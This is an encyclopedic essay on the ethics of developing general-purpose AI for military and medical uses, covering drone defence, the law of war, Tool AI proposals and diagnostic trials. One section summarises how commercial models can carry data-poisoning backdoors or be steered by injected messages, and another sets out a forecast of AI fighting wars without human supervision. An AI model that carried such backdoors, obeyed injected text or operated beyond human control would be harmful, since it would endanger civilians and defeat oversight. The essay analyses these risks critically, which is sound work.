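# The ethics of developing general-purpose AI for military and other high-stakes uses

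## General-purpose AI, military use and high stakes: what the question asks

General-purpose AI is software that people can use for many tasks its makers never specified. Armed forces and hospitals have started to adopt it for work in which a mistake can kill, and some of the companies that build it aim to create machines that match people at nearly all intellectual work. Whether anyone ought to build these systems for such uses is a fairly new question, but discussion of it draws on the older debate over autonomous weapons, the ethics of weapons research, just war theory, and the standards of proof that engineers and doctors apply to dangerous products.

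*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile with an algorithm that can lock on to a stationary target in an emergency without the operator. The algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. It only finds such targets and, unlike a chatbot, cannot draft a supply plan.

US defence staff have had a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT since August 2026. They use it for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Versions of ChatGPT also run inside Maven, the platform US forces use to sort intelligence and pick out targets, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A language model of this kind can summarise an intelligence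 report, draft a plan and write code in one session, though its developers did not build it for any of those jobs in particular.

An engineer can at least specify what the missile has to get right. Wood and colleagues doubt that 800,000 frames are enough, since at ordinary frame rates they amount to between four and nine hours of footage. That comparison probably understates the variety in the data, because well-chosen stills differ from one another far more than successive film frames do. ImageNet, the collection on which much of modern image recognition was developed, has only about 1.3 million training images for 1,000 categories of object. Either way, testing the seeker on tanks under netting, tanks in snow and tractors that look like tanks could settle the question. It is much harder to list the tests that a general-purpose model needs, because its users will decide later what to use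 it for.

### Narrow, general-purpose, and general

Developers build and test a narrow AI system for one task or a small family of tasks. They train a general-purpose model on broad data, and other people can then use it for many tasks nobody specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction, but its examples show how blurry the line is. It counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules and cannot hold a conversation, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related problems, such as how proteins interact. A military vision model would likewise become more general-purpose if a contractor retrained it for ships, then trucks, then faces.

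Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger notion than general-purpose AI. It means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several definitions of AGI and rejects most of them, partly arguing that human cognition is not very general either. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make the idea measurable, using the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. They scored models on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken them, so these scores are a poor guide to current AI.

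The difference between a general-purpose model and AGI matters ethically because the case for one may not be a case for the other. A defence ministry that wants help with intelligence summaries has a reason to buy a general-purpose model, but that need is not in itself a reason to want a machine that can do nearly everything its staff can do.

People also conflate generality, capability and autonomy, which can vary independently. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do. Capability is how well it does them. Autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else, so it has capability without generality. A sea mine has autonomy but little generality or capability. A self-driving car has autonomy and considerable capability, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global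 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leaves it out of scope as a narrow system. Early chatbots built on language models were general enough to discuss any topic, but they often did so badly and acted only when a user typed something.

Researchers on AGI make similar distinctions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a "Levels of AGI" framework, by Morris and others, that separates depth of performance from breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the test-based definition of Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out autonomous agency, so a system might score 100% and still only answer when asked. Products increasingly combine the three properties. An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a general-purpose system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. Some researchers want developers to avoid combining high levels of all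 three properties in one system, and they call the resulting systems tool AI.

### What armed forces do with AI

Wood and colleagues group military AI loosely into four families. One family, decision-support systems, sorts information or recommends actions to a person who decides. Some of these systems process intelligence. The firm Primer, for example, sells software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, then translates and summarises it. Others nominate targets. Israel's Lavender scores people on factors such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address, then ranks them as possible targets. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli analysts.

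An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on a very similar description in September 2026. These systems range from anti-ship missiles that choose among the vessels in a group, to Ukrainian drones that finish an attack after jamming has cut the radio link, to Centaur, an AI pilot from the German firm Helsing. Centaur flew a Gripen fighter, with a human supervisor on board, against a crewed one. Operational support covers maintenance forecasts, air-to-air refuelling and wargames. Administration covers tools such as GAMECHANGER, which searches the Pentagon's policy documents.

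An objection to one family may miss another entirely. Take automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends without much scrutiny. It is a grave charge against a system like Lavender, because an officer with a ranked list on the screen can hand over the decision about who dies while still formally making it. Against a refuelling drone it has little force. It barely touches a missile in its last seconds of flight either, since nobody is there to defer to anything, and the worry becomes whether the seeker is reliable. Maintenance software has a problem of its own: aircraft that crash often take their data with them, so the program learns mostly from survivors. A language model that summarises regulations may swap a legal term for a near-synonym with a different legal effect. (Wood and colleagues also hold that such models have no model of the world at all. That is a contested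 account of how they work, but the worry about legal terms does not depend on it.)

Wood and colleagues conclude that critics and regulators should name the system they mean instead of talking about "AI". This is good advice for narrow systems, and much of the public argument would improve if people took it, but it helps less with general-purpose models. Naming "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" leaves almost everything about the use open, and the same model can be used in three of the four families in one week. Wood and colleagues set aside the context in which a force deploys a system, but for general-purpose models that context is most of what there is to discuss. If the developer cannot keep the model out of a particular use, an objection to that use can therefore also be an objection to building the model.

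### High stakes, and why the question is current

A high-stakes use is one in which an error can kill, seriously injure, wrongly imprison or cause irreversible harm. The label applies to uses rather than products, so ChatGPT has a low-stakes use when it fills in a travel form and a high-stakes use when it helps choose a missile's target. High-stakes uses also exist outside the military. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names healthcare and critical infrastructure, and finds that current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. The report covers evidence only up to December 2025, and the field changes quickly.

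Adoption has gone ahead anyway. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows". *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the office did not say which missions it had in mind. In May 2026 the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) listed eight companies in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* whose AI would run on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute over limits on use. The dispute led the Pentagon to blacklist the company, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting that September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).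 The department also said that 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI platform within five months, a figure that measures take-up but not accuracy. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in July that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the phrase about lawful use.

### Four acts, each with its own justification

"Developing AI for the military" covers at least four acts: researching, building, acquiring and using it. Different people perform these acts, and they know different things at the time.

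In image recognition, for example, a university group that publishes a better way to find objects in photographs cannot know whether the next person to use the method will sort X-rays or aim missiles, while engineers who build a missile seeker know what it is for. A ministry that acquires the missile has to decide whether its forces should have such a weapon. It should also carry out a legal weapons review, in which a state checks that a new weapon can be used lawfully before adopting it. The officer who fires the missile has to justify hitting a particular target. A good answer at one stage does not settle the next. An officer might be right to fire a missile that the manufacturer was wrong to sell to many of its other customers, and a strike can be unlawful even if the ministry was right to buy the missile.

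Weapons research is narrower than military research. It produces designs for new or better means of harming people. Training a general-purpose model does not obviously fit that description, but adapting one to select targets comes much closer.

Contract records partly show how closely AI companies are involved in the military's later use of their models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Under the 2025 agreements, the companies were to build prototypes for purposes from "warfighting" to logistics, and the Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats to inform their work. The Pentagon hoped to see their models repeatedly refined for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work inside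 combatant commands. OpenAI replies that its agreement rules out directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Even so, a company whose staff work alongside the people planning operations can hardly say that it only built a product and others chose how to use it.

### The rules for fighting and the ethics of preparing

Anyone who uses a weapon in an armed conflict is subject to the law of war, and three of its rules recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires that attacks be aimed only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be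 different from what they believed. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the core rules as customary law.

Suppose a tank stands in the street beside a clinic. A weapon with a good seeker can identify the tank, which is part of distinction. But it cannot weigh the harm to patients against the tank's military value, and it does not detect that the crew are climbing out with their hands up. Either a person must handle those matters or the machine must be able to. "Meaningful human control" refers to the first option, in which people are involved with enough understanding, time and power to change what a system does. Without it, critics fear a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

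These rules belong to the ethics of fighting a war (jus in bello), which philosophers distinguish from the ethics of going to war (jus ad bellum). The ethics of going to war covers matters such as just cause, last resort and whether the war as a whole does more harm than good. On the traditional view, the rules of fighting bind both sides equally, whichever is in the right. A third body of principles, just preparation for war (jus ante bellum), governs how a state arms and trains before any war, and most AI development falls under it.

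Preparation is hard to judge because the people who build a system cannot know which war it will serve in, or under what government. Arming can also make war less likely by deterring a rival, or more likely by frightening one. Building a seeker that never broke a rule of fighting might still be bad if owning it tempted a government into wars it would otherwise have avoided. Defenders of military AI can answer that a state also fails jus ante bellum if it neglects its preparations, because it wrongs the citizens it will one day have to protect.

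The dispute over general-purpose AI comes down to three questions. Do military and other high-stakes uses need general capability, or would narrow systems be enough? Where they need it, is it permissible to build a general system, given what else it can do and who else may obtain it? And what would a developer or a state have to show, and to whom, before building one?

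## Whether military tasks need general capability

An armed force might want a general system because it saves staff time, because one model is cheaper to buy than forty, or because a rival has one. A stronger reason would be that the force cannot do some important job without it. Set out in steps, that argument runs:

1. Some legitimate military aim is important enough to justify developing whatever it takes to achieve it.
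2. Narrow systems cannot achieve it.
3. General capability would achieve it.
4. So developing general capability is justified.

Premise 1 is easy to grant for some aims, such as stopping explosive drones from hitting a town's power station, but harder to grant when the aim is to stay ahead of rivals. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) calls the move to AI-enabled warfare a race and tells the US military to build on its lead. No fixed level of capability is enough to stay ahead, because the level needed rises whenever a rival improves. For this aim, premise 2 is therefore true however well narrow systems work.

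"Whatever it takes" is also too strong. If the only way to stop the drones were to poison the city where workers assemble them, the town's need would not make that permissible. A more careful version of premise 1 would allow only means whose harms are not excessive. The argument would then need a further premise about the harms of general AI, because 4 would not follow from 1, 2 and 3 alone.

Premise 2 has a different problem. It compares narrow software with general software and leaves people out. A force's alternative to general software is narrow systems together with staff and ordinary equipment, and a sergeant with a radio can often do what the narrow system can't.

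A general-purpose model is useful for a task if people do the task better with it than they do now. It is better if it beats the best mix of narrow systems and people that the force could have instead, and necessary only if no such mix would be good enough. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told senators that using AI better than any adversary would give the United States an advantage. That may well be true, but it is a claim that AI is better, and it covers AI of every kind, whereas Premise 2 requires general-purpose models to be necessary.

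### Defending a town against drones

Russia's Geran-2 is a licensed copy of the Iranian Shahed-136, a cheap drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*, by Jack Watling, describes how Ukraine learned to stop it. The drones flew too low for most radars, so Ukraine built a dense network of cheap acoustic sensors and put their reports on a digital map that all air defence units shared. Crews with machine guns and searchlights then drove to the projected flight paths. This worked at first but took about 50,000 people. Russia responded by flying the drones at up to 13,000 feet, above the reach of the guns. Britain and Ukraine then developed Octopus, an interceptor drone that climbs to the Geran's altitude and uses image recognition to steer itself in the last phase of flight.

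Suppose a town has to organise a defence of this kind. The work divides roughly as follows.

| Task | What a narrow system does | What a general-purpose model adds | What a person could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks engine noise or a drone's shape out of sensor data | Useful when a new type appears and nobody has training images of it | Checking doubtful sightings |
| Tracking | Predicts each drone's path and corrects it with every report | Very little | Querying tracks that make no sense |
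| Interception | Steers the interceptor in the last seconds | Nothing so far | Launching, and calling off |
| Allocation | Works out which interceptor to send at which drone | Very little | Deciding what each site is worth |
| Planning | Tests layouts of sensors and launchers in simulation | Useful, and possibly better, at drafting plans from mixed documents | Choosing the plan |
| Communication | Sends fixed alerts | Better at translating, summarising and answering questions | Most of it, more slowly |

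Tracking a moving object does not require general-purpose AI. Since the 1960s, engineers have used filters that predict where an object will be a moment later, compare the prediction with the next sensor report, and adjust their estimate.

Interception needs a small, fast program that runs on a cheap airframe, nearly the opposite of a large general-purpose model. The program also needs suitable training images. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes a secure collection of visual and thermal images of aerial targets, taken in different weather and at different times of day, which firms use to train their recognition software. The ministry reports that one developer can now automate 95% of the interception process, but does not explain what the other 5% is. According to the National Security and Defense Council of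 Ukraine, interceptor drones succeed on more than 60% of missions and cost less than 4% as much per kill as a Western missile.

Allocating interceptors to drones can be written as a formula. If V is the value of the site a drone is heading for, p is the chance that one interceptor brings the drone down, and n is the number of interceptors sent, then the expected loss from that drone is V × (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the interceptors succeed or fail independently. The software looks for the assignment with the smallest total expected loss across all the drones. Suppose one drone is heading for a hospital worth 10 and another for a warehouse worth 4, and there are three interceptors that each work 60% of the time. Sending all three at the first drone gives an expected loss of 4.64, while sending two at the first and one at the second gives 3.2, the lowest possible. If the warehouse is worth only 1,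 the best choice is to send all three at the first drone and leave the warehouse undefended. The problem is hard to solve exactly for large raids, though fast approximations exist. The software can't determine what a hospital is worth, so a person has to make that moral and political judgement before the raid, when there is time to consider it.

Detection is less clear-cut, because tests comparing general and specialised systems have given mixed results. An "open-vocabulary" detector looks for whatever object the user names, while an ordinary detector knows a fixed list. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several open-vocabulary detectors on aerial images with no extra training, and the best found only about a quarter of the objects. *BlueGlass* (2025) compared general vision-language models with a detector tuned to each set of images. The tuned detector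 did better on every test except the open-vocabulary one, and on two of the sets it was two to three times as accurate.

On the other side, *Annotation Free Spacecraft Detection and Segmentation using Vision Language Models* (2026) found that one general model could locate spacecraft without any labelled examples, scoring above 90% on a fairly lenient measure. Two other general models did badly on most of the same images. *DroneFINE* (2026) tuned a general vision-language detector on pictures taken from drones and beat the previous best system on a standard test by 2.3%. None of these tests used pictures of attacking drones, so they apply to the town only by analogy. They suggest that a general detector is useful when examples are scarce, such as in the first weeks after a new Geran model appears, and that a detector tuned to the job does better once examples exist.

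Premise 3 also looks doubtful here, because more intelligence would not supply much of what the town lacks. Unmanned Airspace reports a Ukrainian defence ministry count of 5,833 drones stopped out of 6,462 in March 2026, or about 90%, along with other estimates nearer 80%. Roughly 630 to 1,300 drones therefore got through that month. Watling's account suggests why this kind of defence fails to stop some attacks. Cheap interceptors have a short range, so an attacker can fly around them. Jet-powered Gerans may cross the defended area before an interceptor can climb to meet them. Interceptor drones do not stop cruise and ballistic missiles, which inflict the heavy damage. Octopus was ready for mass production at the start of 2025 but had to wait until autumn while the Ukrainian government dealt with intellectual-property problems. A cleverer planner might help a little with all of these problems,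 but the town would still run out of interceptors.

### The case for generality

The table lists the six tasks as if they were fixed, but the enemy works hard to change them. Russia flew its drones low, then high, then low again once Ukraine had cut back its machine-gun crews. Each change invalidated an assumption built into somebody's equipment. A narrow system cannot detect that its own task has changed, so something more general has to do it.

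So far, people have mostly done this work. A general-purpose model could plausibly make them faster by sorting the first images of a new drone, comparing reports from different regions, or rewriting the tracking code overnight. This is a good argument for using the model during development, where an engineer can test its output before anyone relies on it, but not for putting it in charge of the interceptors.

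The strongest argument for general capability is probably the need to combine different kinds of information. A tracking filter can merge radar and sound because both give a position, but it can't use a farmer's phone call, an intercepted message or a rumour about a launch site. A language model can read all three and connect them, and no existing narrow system does this well across every subject that might come up. Staff officers can do it, but they work slowly and get tired.

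Some evidence on planning comes from DASH, a series of trials the US Air Force ran in 2025, in which officers and software drew up "courses of action", or outline plans for a military problem. In the second trial, software teams had two weeks to build custom planning tools. These tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the tools' plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather, and a tired officer could easily miss them.

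The AI tools did much better in the third trial. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best tool's plans were viable 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans. But the officers faced unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress, with about 20 pages of new material to remember, while the winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing for its software in advance. Drawing up courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could execute, and the colonel in charge said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Despite these caveats, the gap is large enough to be decent evidence that AI is useful for planning. It doesn't help much with premise 2, because the Air Force did not name the companies or describe their tools, so the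 best one may have been either a general-purpose model or a purpose-built planner.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine language models of different sizes on 136 scenarios from military history. Small models that can run on a device in the field broke the law of war in nearly 70% of cases, while the leading closed models mostly complied with it. This favours the more capable models for any planning that involves targets. However, all the models' tactical reasoning collapsed in complex terrain and when one side was much stronger, conditions found in many wars. The models that did best usually run in distant data centres, and an enemy can cut the connection. Compressing a model to fit smaller hardware sharply reduced its performance.

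### Speed, and a war run by AGI

James Lacey, who teaches at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any force that keeps people in the loop, or even supervising from outside it, will lose. He imagines thousands of drone swarms fighting at once while software agents attack networks and satellites, on a battlefield that changes every second. Commanders would write down their intent in advance, perhaps in tens of thousands of pages, and give no orders after that.

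Lacey supports the forecast with recent experience. By this account, the Maven targeting platform made US targeting five times faster, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude brought another tenfold gain, which allowed more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That rate shows that a general-purpose model can greatly speed up a staff process, but it doesn't measure how many strikes hit the right targets.

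Most of the essay's argument is about autonomy rather than general capability. If a person takes ten seconds to approve an interception and the drone arrives in five, the town needs a system that can act without approval, but this does not show that the system must be able to do anything else. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence makes the same case for its interceptors, calling autonomy "critically important" against mass attacks, and by autonomy it means software that finds, identifies and destroys aerial targets. Speed is, if anything, a reason to prefer narrow systems, because a small program responds faster than a large one.

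One of Lacey's own examples supports the same conclusion. A swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 drones on the first target, and a command agent reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. This is the same allocation problem as in the hospital and the warehouse, with larger numbers. Makers of counter-drone equipment already sell narrow systems for this kind of allocation. New Geopolitics' *Next-generation Counter-Drone Systems* describes one that is supposed to let a single operator control about 100 interceptors, although it is unproven in combat.

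The need to follow written intent is a better argument for generality. Software that acts on thousands of pages of instructions, in situations their writers did not foresee, has to understand language and a good deal about the world. Lacey has identified something that narrow systems cannot do. But the need arises only because the scenario has removed the people who would interpret the orders. The argument is also hard to reconcile with premise 3. Lacey accepts that AGI may be brittle outside its training data, and expects it to pursue the commander's intent without moral considerations unless staff have written them in. A government that wins the first battle but can no longer direct its own forces has not clearly achieved its aim.

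Lacey also concedes that AGI may take decades or never arrive, but argues that this would make little difference to planners because the US military is so good at producing specialised data for training AI for war. Lacey calls the result "warfighting-specific AGI", though in ordinary usage it is a narrow system or a family of them. If it would serve nearly as well as AGI, premise 2 is false.

The US Congress has not found that the armed forces need AGI either. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, with the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its heads. The text, in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee these jobs among others:

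- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or achieve AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, and study whether adversaries are pursuing it
- propose guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical, and assess whether people will be able to override the systems

A report is due by 31 January 2027, with its unclassified part open to the public, and the committee's authority ends that December. The section covers how the department should adopt AGI and how it would affect operations, which is a somewhat different question from which missions would fail without it. It does not define AGI or order anyone to build it. Senator Jim Banks suggested six areas of study, including China's progress, sabotage and secret data centres, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Banks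 Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). None of the six covers which military tasks need AGI. The Pentagon has meanwhile renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", though the office's mission stays the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

### What commercial models bring with them

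Apart from differences in performance, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that general-purpose models bring new weaknesses into any military system that uses them. They call these models "foundation models" and write mainly about their use in intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

Developers train these models on a large part of the web. An attacker can plant misleading pages there for developers to collect, which is called data poisoning. The attacker may aim to create a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a certain phrase or image appears. Developers also hire many people to rate a model's answers, and a hostile rater can use those ratings to encourage harmful behaviour. Military engineering normally guards against sabotage through traceability, a record of where every part came from and who worked on it. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that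 no such record exists for the data and labour behind a commercial model. Additional military training does not remove sabotage already present in the model.

If the town's planning cell uses a commercial model to read incoming messages from spotters, anyone who can get a message into that channel can try to steer the model with it. A tracking filter can't be steered this way because it doesn't interpret language.

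Khlaaf and colleagues also worry about personal data. Commercial models learn from information about ordinary people, attackers have shown that they can extract some of it, and an enemy could use it to find and target those people. For both reasons, Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models, and they want governments to find out whether military-only models are feasible. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar view among defence commentators, that armed forces must develop their own language models to adopt the technology fully. The Pentagon, by contrast, offers its staff commercial models. Vincent reported that its staff portal now includes Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini.

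The security argument is broadly right but needs qualifying. Attackers can poison or fool narrow systems too, although a defence ministry can check a set of images its own soldiers collected far more thoroughly than it can check the web. Narrow systems are not necessarily accurate either. Khlaaf and colleagues' gravest examples are Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used to pick targets in Gaza, and they acknowledge that neither is a foundation model. They also accept that a military-only model would still make mistakes and leak data. A ministry that follows their advice by training its own general-purpose model still relies on general capability and becomes another developer of it.

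### Tool AI and methods that people can explain

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a way to get most of the benefit without AGI, defined here as a single system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent AGI and developers to build Tool AI instead.

The proposal relies heavily on composite systems. Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* describes joining many components, some AI and some ordinary software, so that people can follow what passes between them. The whole system may be general and capable even if no single part comes close to AGI. The town's defence is already built roughly this way. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Layered Counter-UAS Initiative* (2026) describes a similar project to connect sensors, command systems and weapons in layers.

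Aguirre wants a guarantee for any tool that acts by itself, meaning a stated chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Suppose the town's detector mistakes a light aircraft for a Geran once in 1,000 times, and a separate check against flight plans misses the mistake once in 100. Together they would fail once in 100,000 times if the failures were independent, but one jammed data link might cause both. So a system built from well-tested parts still needs testing as a whole.

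Aguirre argues that an AGI race between the United States and China would determine which country falls first to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre instead proposes an "Apollo project" for secure chips, software with mathematically proven properties and AI tools for science. This would strengthen a country's defences in many ways, but it would not by itself stop a Geran drone. Aguirre's claim that AGI would absorb power instead of granting it is also a forecast, and Lacey, for one, does not share it.

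In *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications* (2022), Neil Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compares AI methods by accuracy, speed, storage, tolerance of bad input, and how well they can explain their results. For military use, Rowe favours methods that are simple to explain. A rule-based program can show that it classified a vehicle as hostile because of its markings and location, and an officer can dispute either point. A neural network's calculation is usually too complex to explain this way.

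Rowe's test does not cleanly separate narrow systems from general ones. The allocation formula passes easily because anyone can see why it left the warehouse undefended. The interceptor's image recogniser fails, even though it is also very narrow. A language model will explain its plan fluently, but the explanation may not match how it arrived at the plan. Rowe does not think human involvement solves the problem, because people have their own biases and may handle less information than the software.

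### Whether tools stay tools

A common reply to Aguirre is that limited tools gradually become agents. The town's commander, for example, begins by approving every launch. After a night when approvals come too late, the commander lets the software launch at anything slow and low, and a month later at anything on the map. Aguirre partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

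Tools do drift toward greater autonomy, but the results depend on the tool. An interceptor that gains autonomy still only intercepts, while a general-purpose model that gains autonomy can write code, send messages and operate other software. A developer can often give a model this autonomy by building a modest program around it. The drift is therefore mainly an objection to using general models under close human control, and a reason to prefer narrow components.

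Another reply is that general models have overtaken specialised ones, so a narrow model is now a worse one. For language this is largely true, but one small specialised model may be an exception. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 1.6 million records from military sources and compared it with GPT-5, then among the best models available. They report that it matched or beat GPT-5 in most of their military tests, with three wins, seven ties and two losses in twelve comparisons. The ties are weak evidence because some of the tests were short. On the 142 cyber questions, the small model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at the middle reasoning setting, and this still counted as a tie. On questions for combat medics, with both models reasoning at length, it made about 70% more errors. The researchers work for the company that sells the model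 and keep the questions secret.

The small model also began as a general one, which OpenAI had released openly. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, likewise trained a general model with 8 billion parameters on US military doctrine and defence news. They mixed in hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples to preserve its general abilities. The *DroneFINE* researchers also made a specialist model from a general one, working with images.

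For reading, summarising and translating, a general-purpose model is better than older narrow software, and developers currently need one even to build a specialised tool. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that general capability is necessary, and models that anyone can already download meet the need. For planning, the evidence supports the claim that a general-purpose model is useful, but doesn't settle whether it is better than narrow software. For tracking, allocation and the last seconds of an interception, the evidence doesn't show that one is even useful. No task in the town's defence requires AGI, and the scenario that seems to require it assumes that people have been removed from the defence.

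## Whether medicine and other civilian high-stakes work needs general capability

The argument that general capability is necessary faces fewer objections in medicine than in the military, because the objections to killing do not apply and hardly anyone objects to finding tumours. The remaining questions are whether doctors need a general system and what else such a system might do. The narrow alternative is also easier to identify in medicine, because hospitals have used narrow AI for years and researchers have tested some of it in large trials.

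### Reading mammograms

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is usual. In the other group, AI software first sorted the examinations, sending some to one radiologist and others to two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

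With the software, screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. False alarms did not rise, as screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups. The software also reduced the amount of reading radiologists had to do.

The figure of 67 probably overstates the benefit to patients. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. But interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, and chance could explain a drop of that size. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening anyway, and a few might never have made anyone ill. The trial's main purpose was to check that the software would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the software met that standard.

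*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a narrow system on 115,973 cases. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled 65 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 55.

Mammography suits a narrow system because it involves one kind of image and one main question, and the right answer usually becomes known with time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software flags areas for a doctor to examine.

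### Working out what is wrong with a patient

When a patient arrives with a fever and low oxygen, nobody knows yet which narrow tool to use. Researchers built diagnostic programs for kidney disease, pathology and trauma decades ago. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), these programs did not spread widely, partly because experts had to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases. A language model has already learned much of this information from text.

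MAI-DxO, a system built by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks tests, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes. The panel can question the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

The researchers simulated patients using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each case file to a second language model, which reveals a finding only when the panel asks for it. If the panel orders a test that the real doctors never ran, this model makes up a plausible result. A third model grades the final diagnosis.

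In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

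These gaps are large, but the comparison favours the software. Each physician worked alone, whereas a hospital would send many of these patients to specialists. Looking things up raised the physicians' score by 14 points, and asking a colleague might well have raised it further. None of the journal cases involves a healthy patient, so a system that always proposed a rare disease would not lose points for doing so. Nobody was treated in the comparison, but Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

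Other studies of general models should be read with similar care. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but did badly at listing the other diseases that might explain the symptoms. Doctors need that list before most of the results are in. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, AI professor Gustavo Carneiro complained that a press release had called another model better than doctors at emergency room decisions when the model had only given second opinions.

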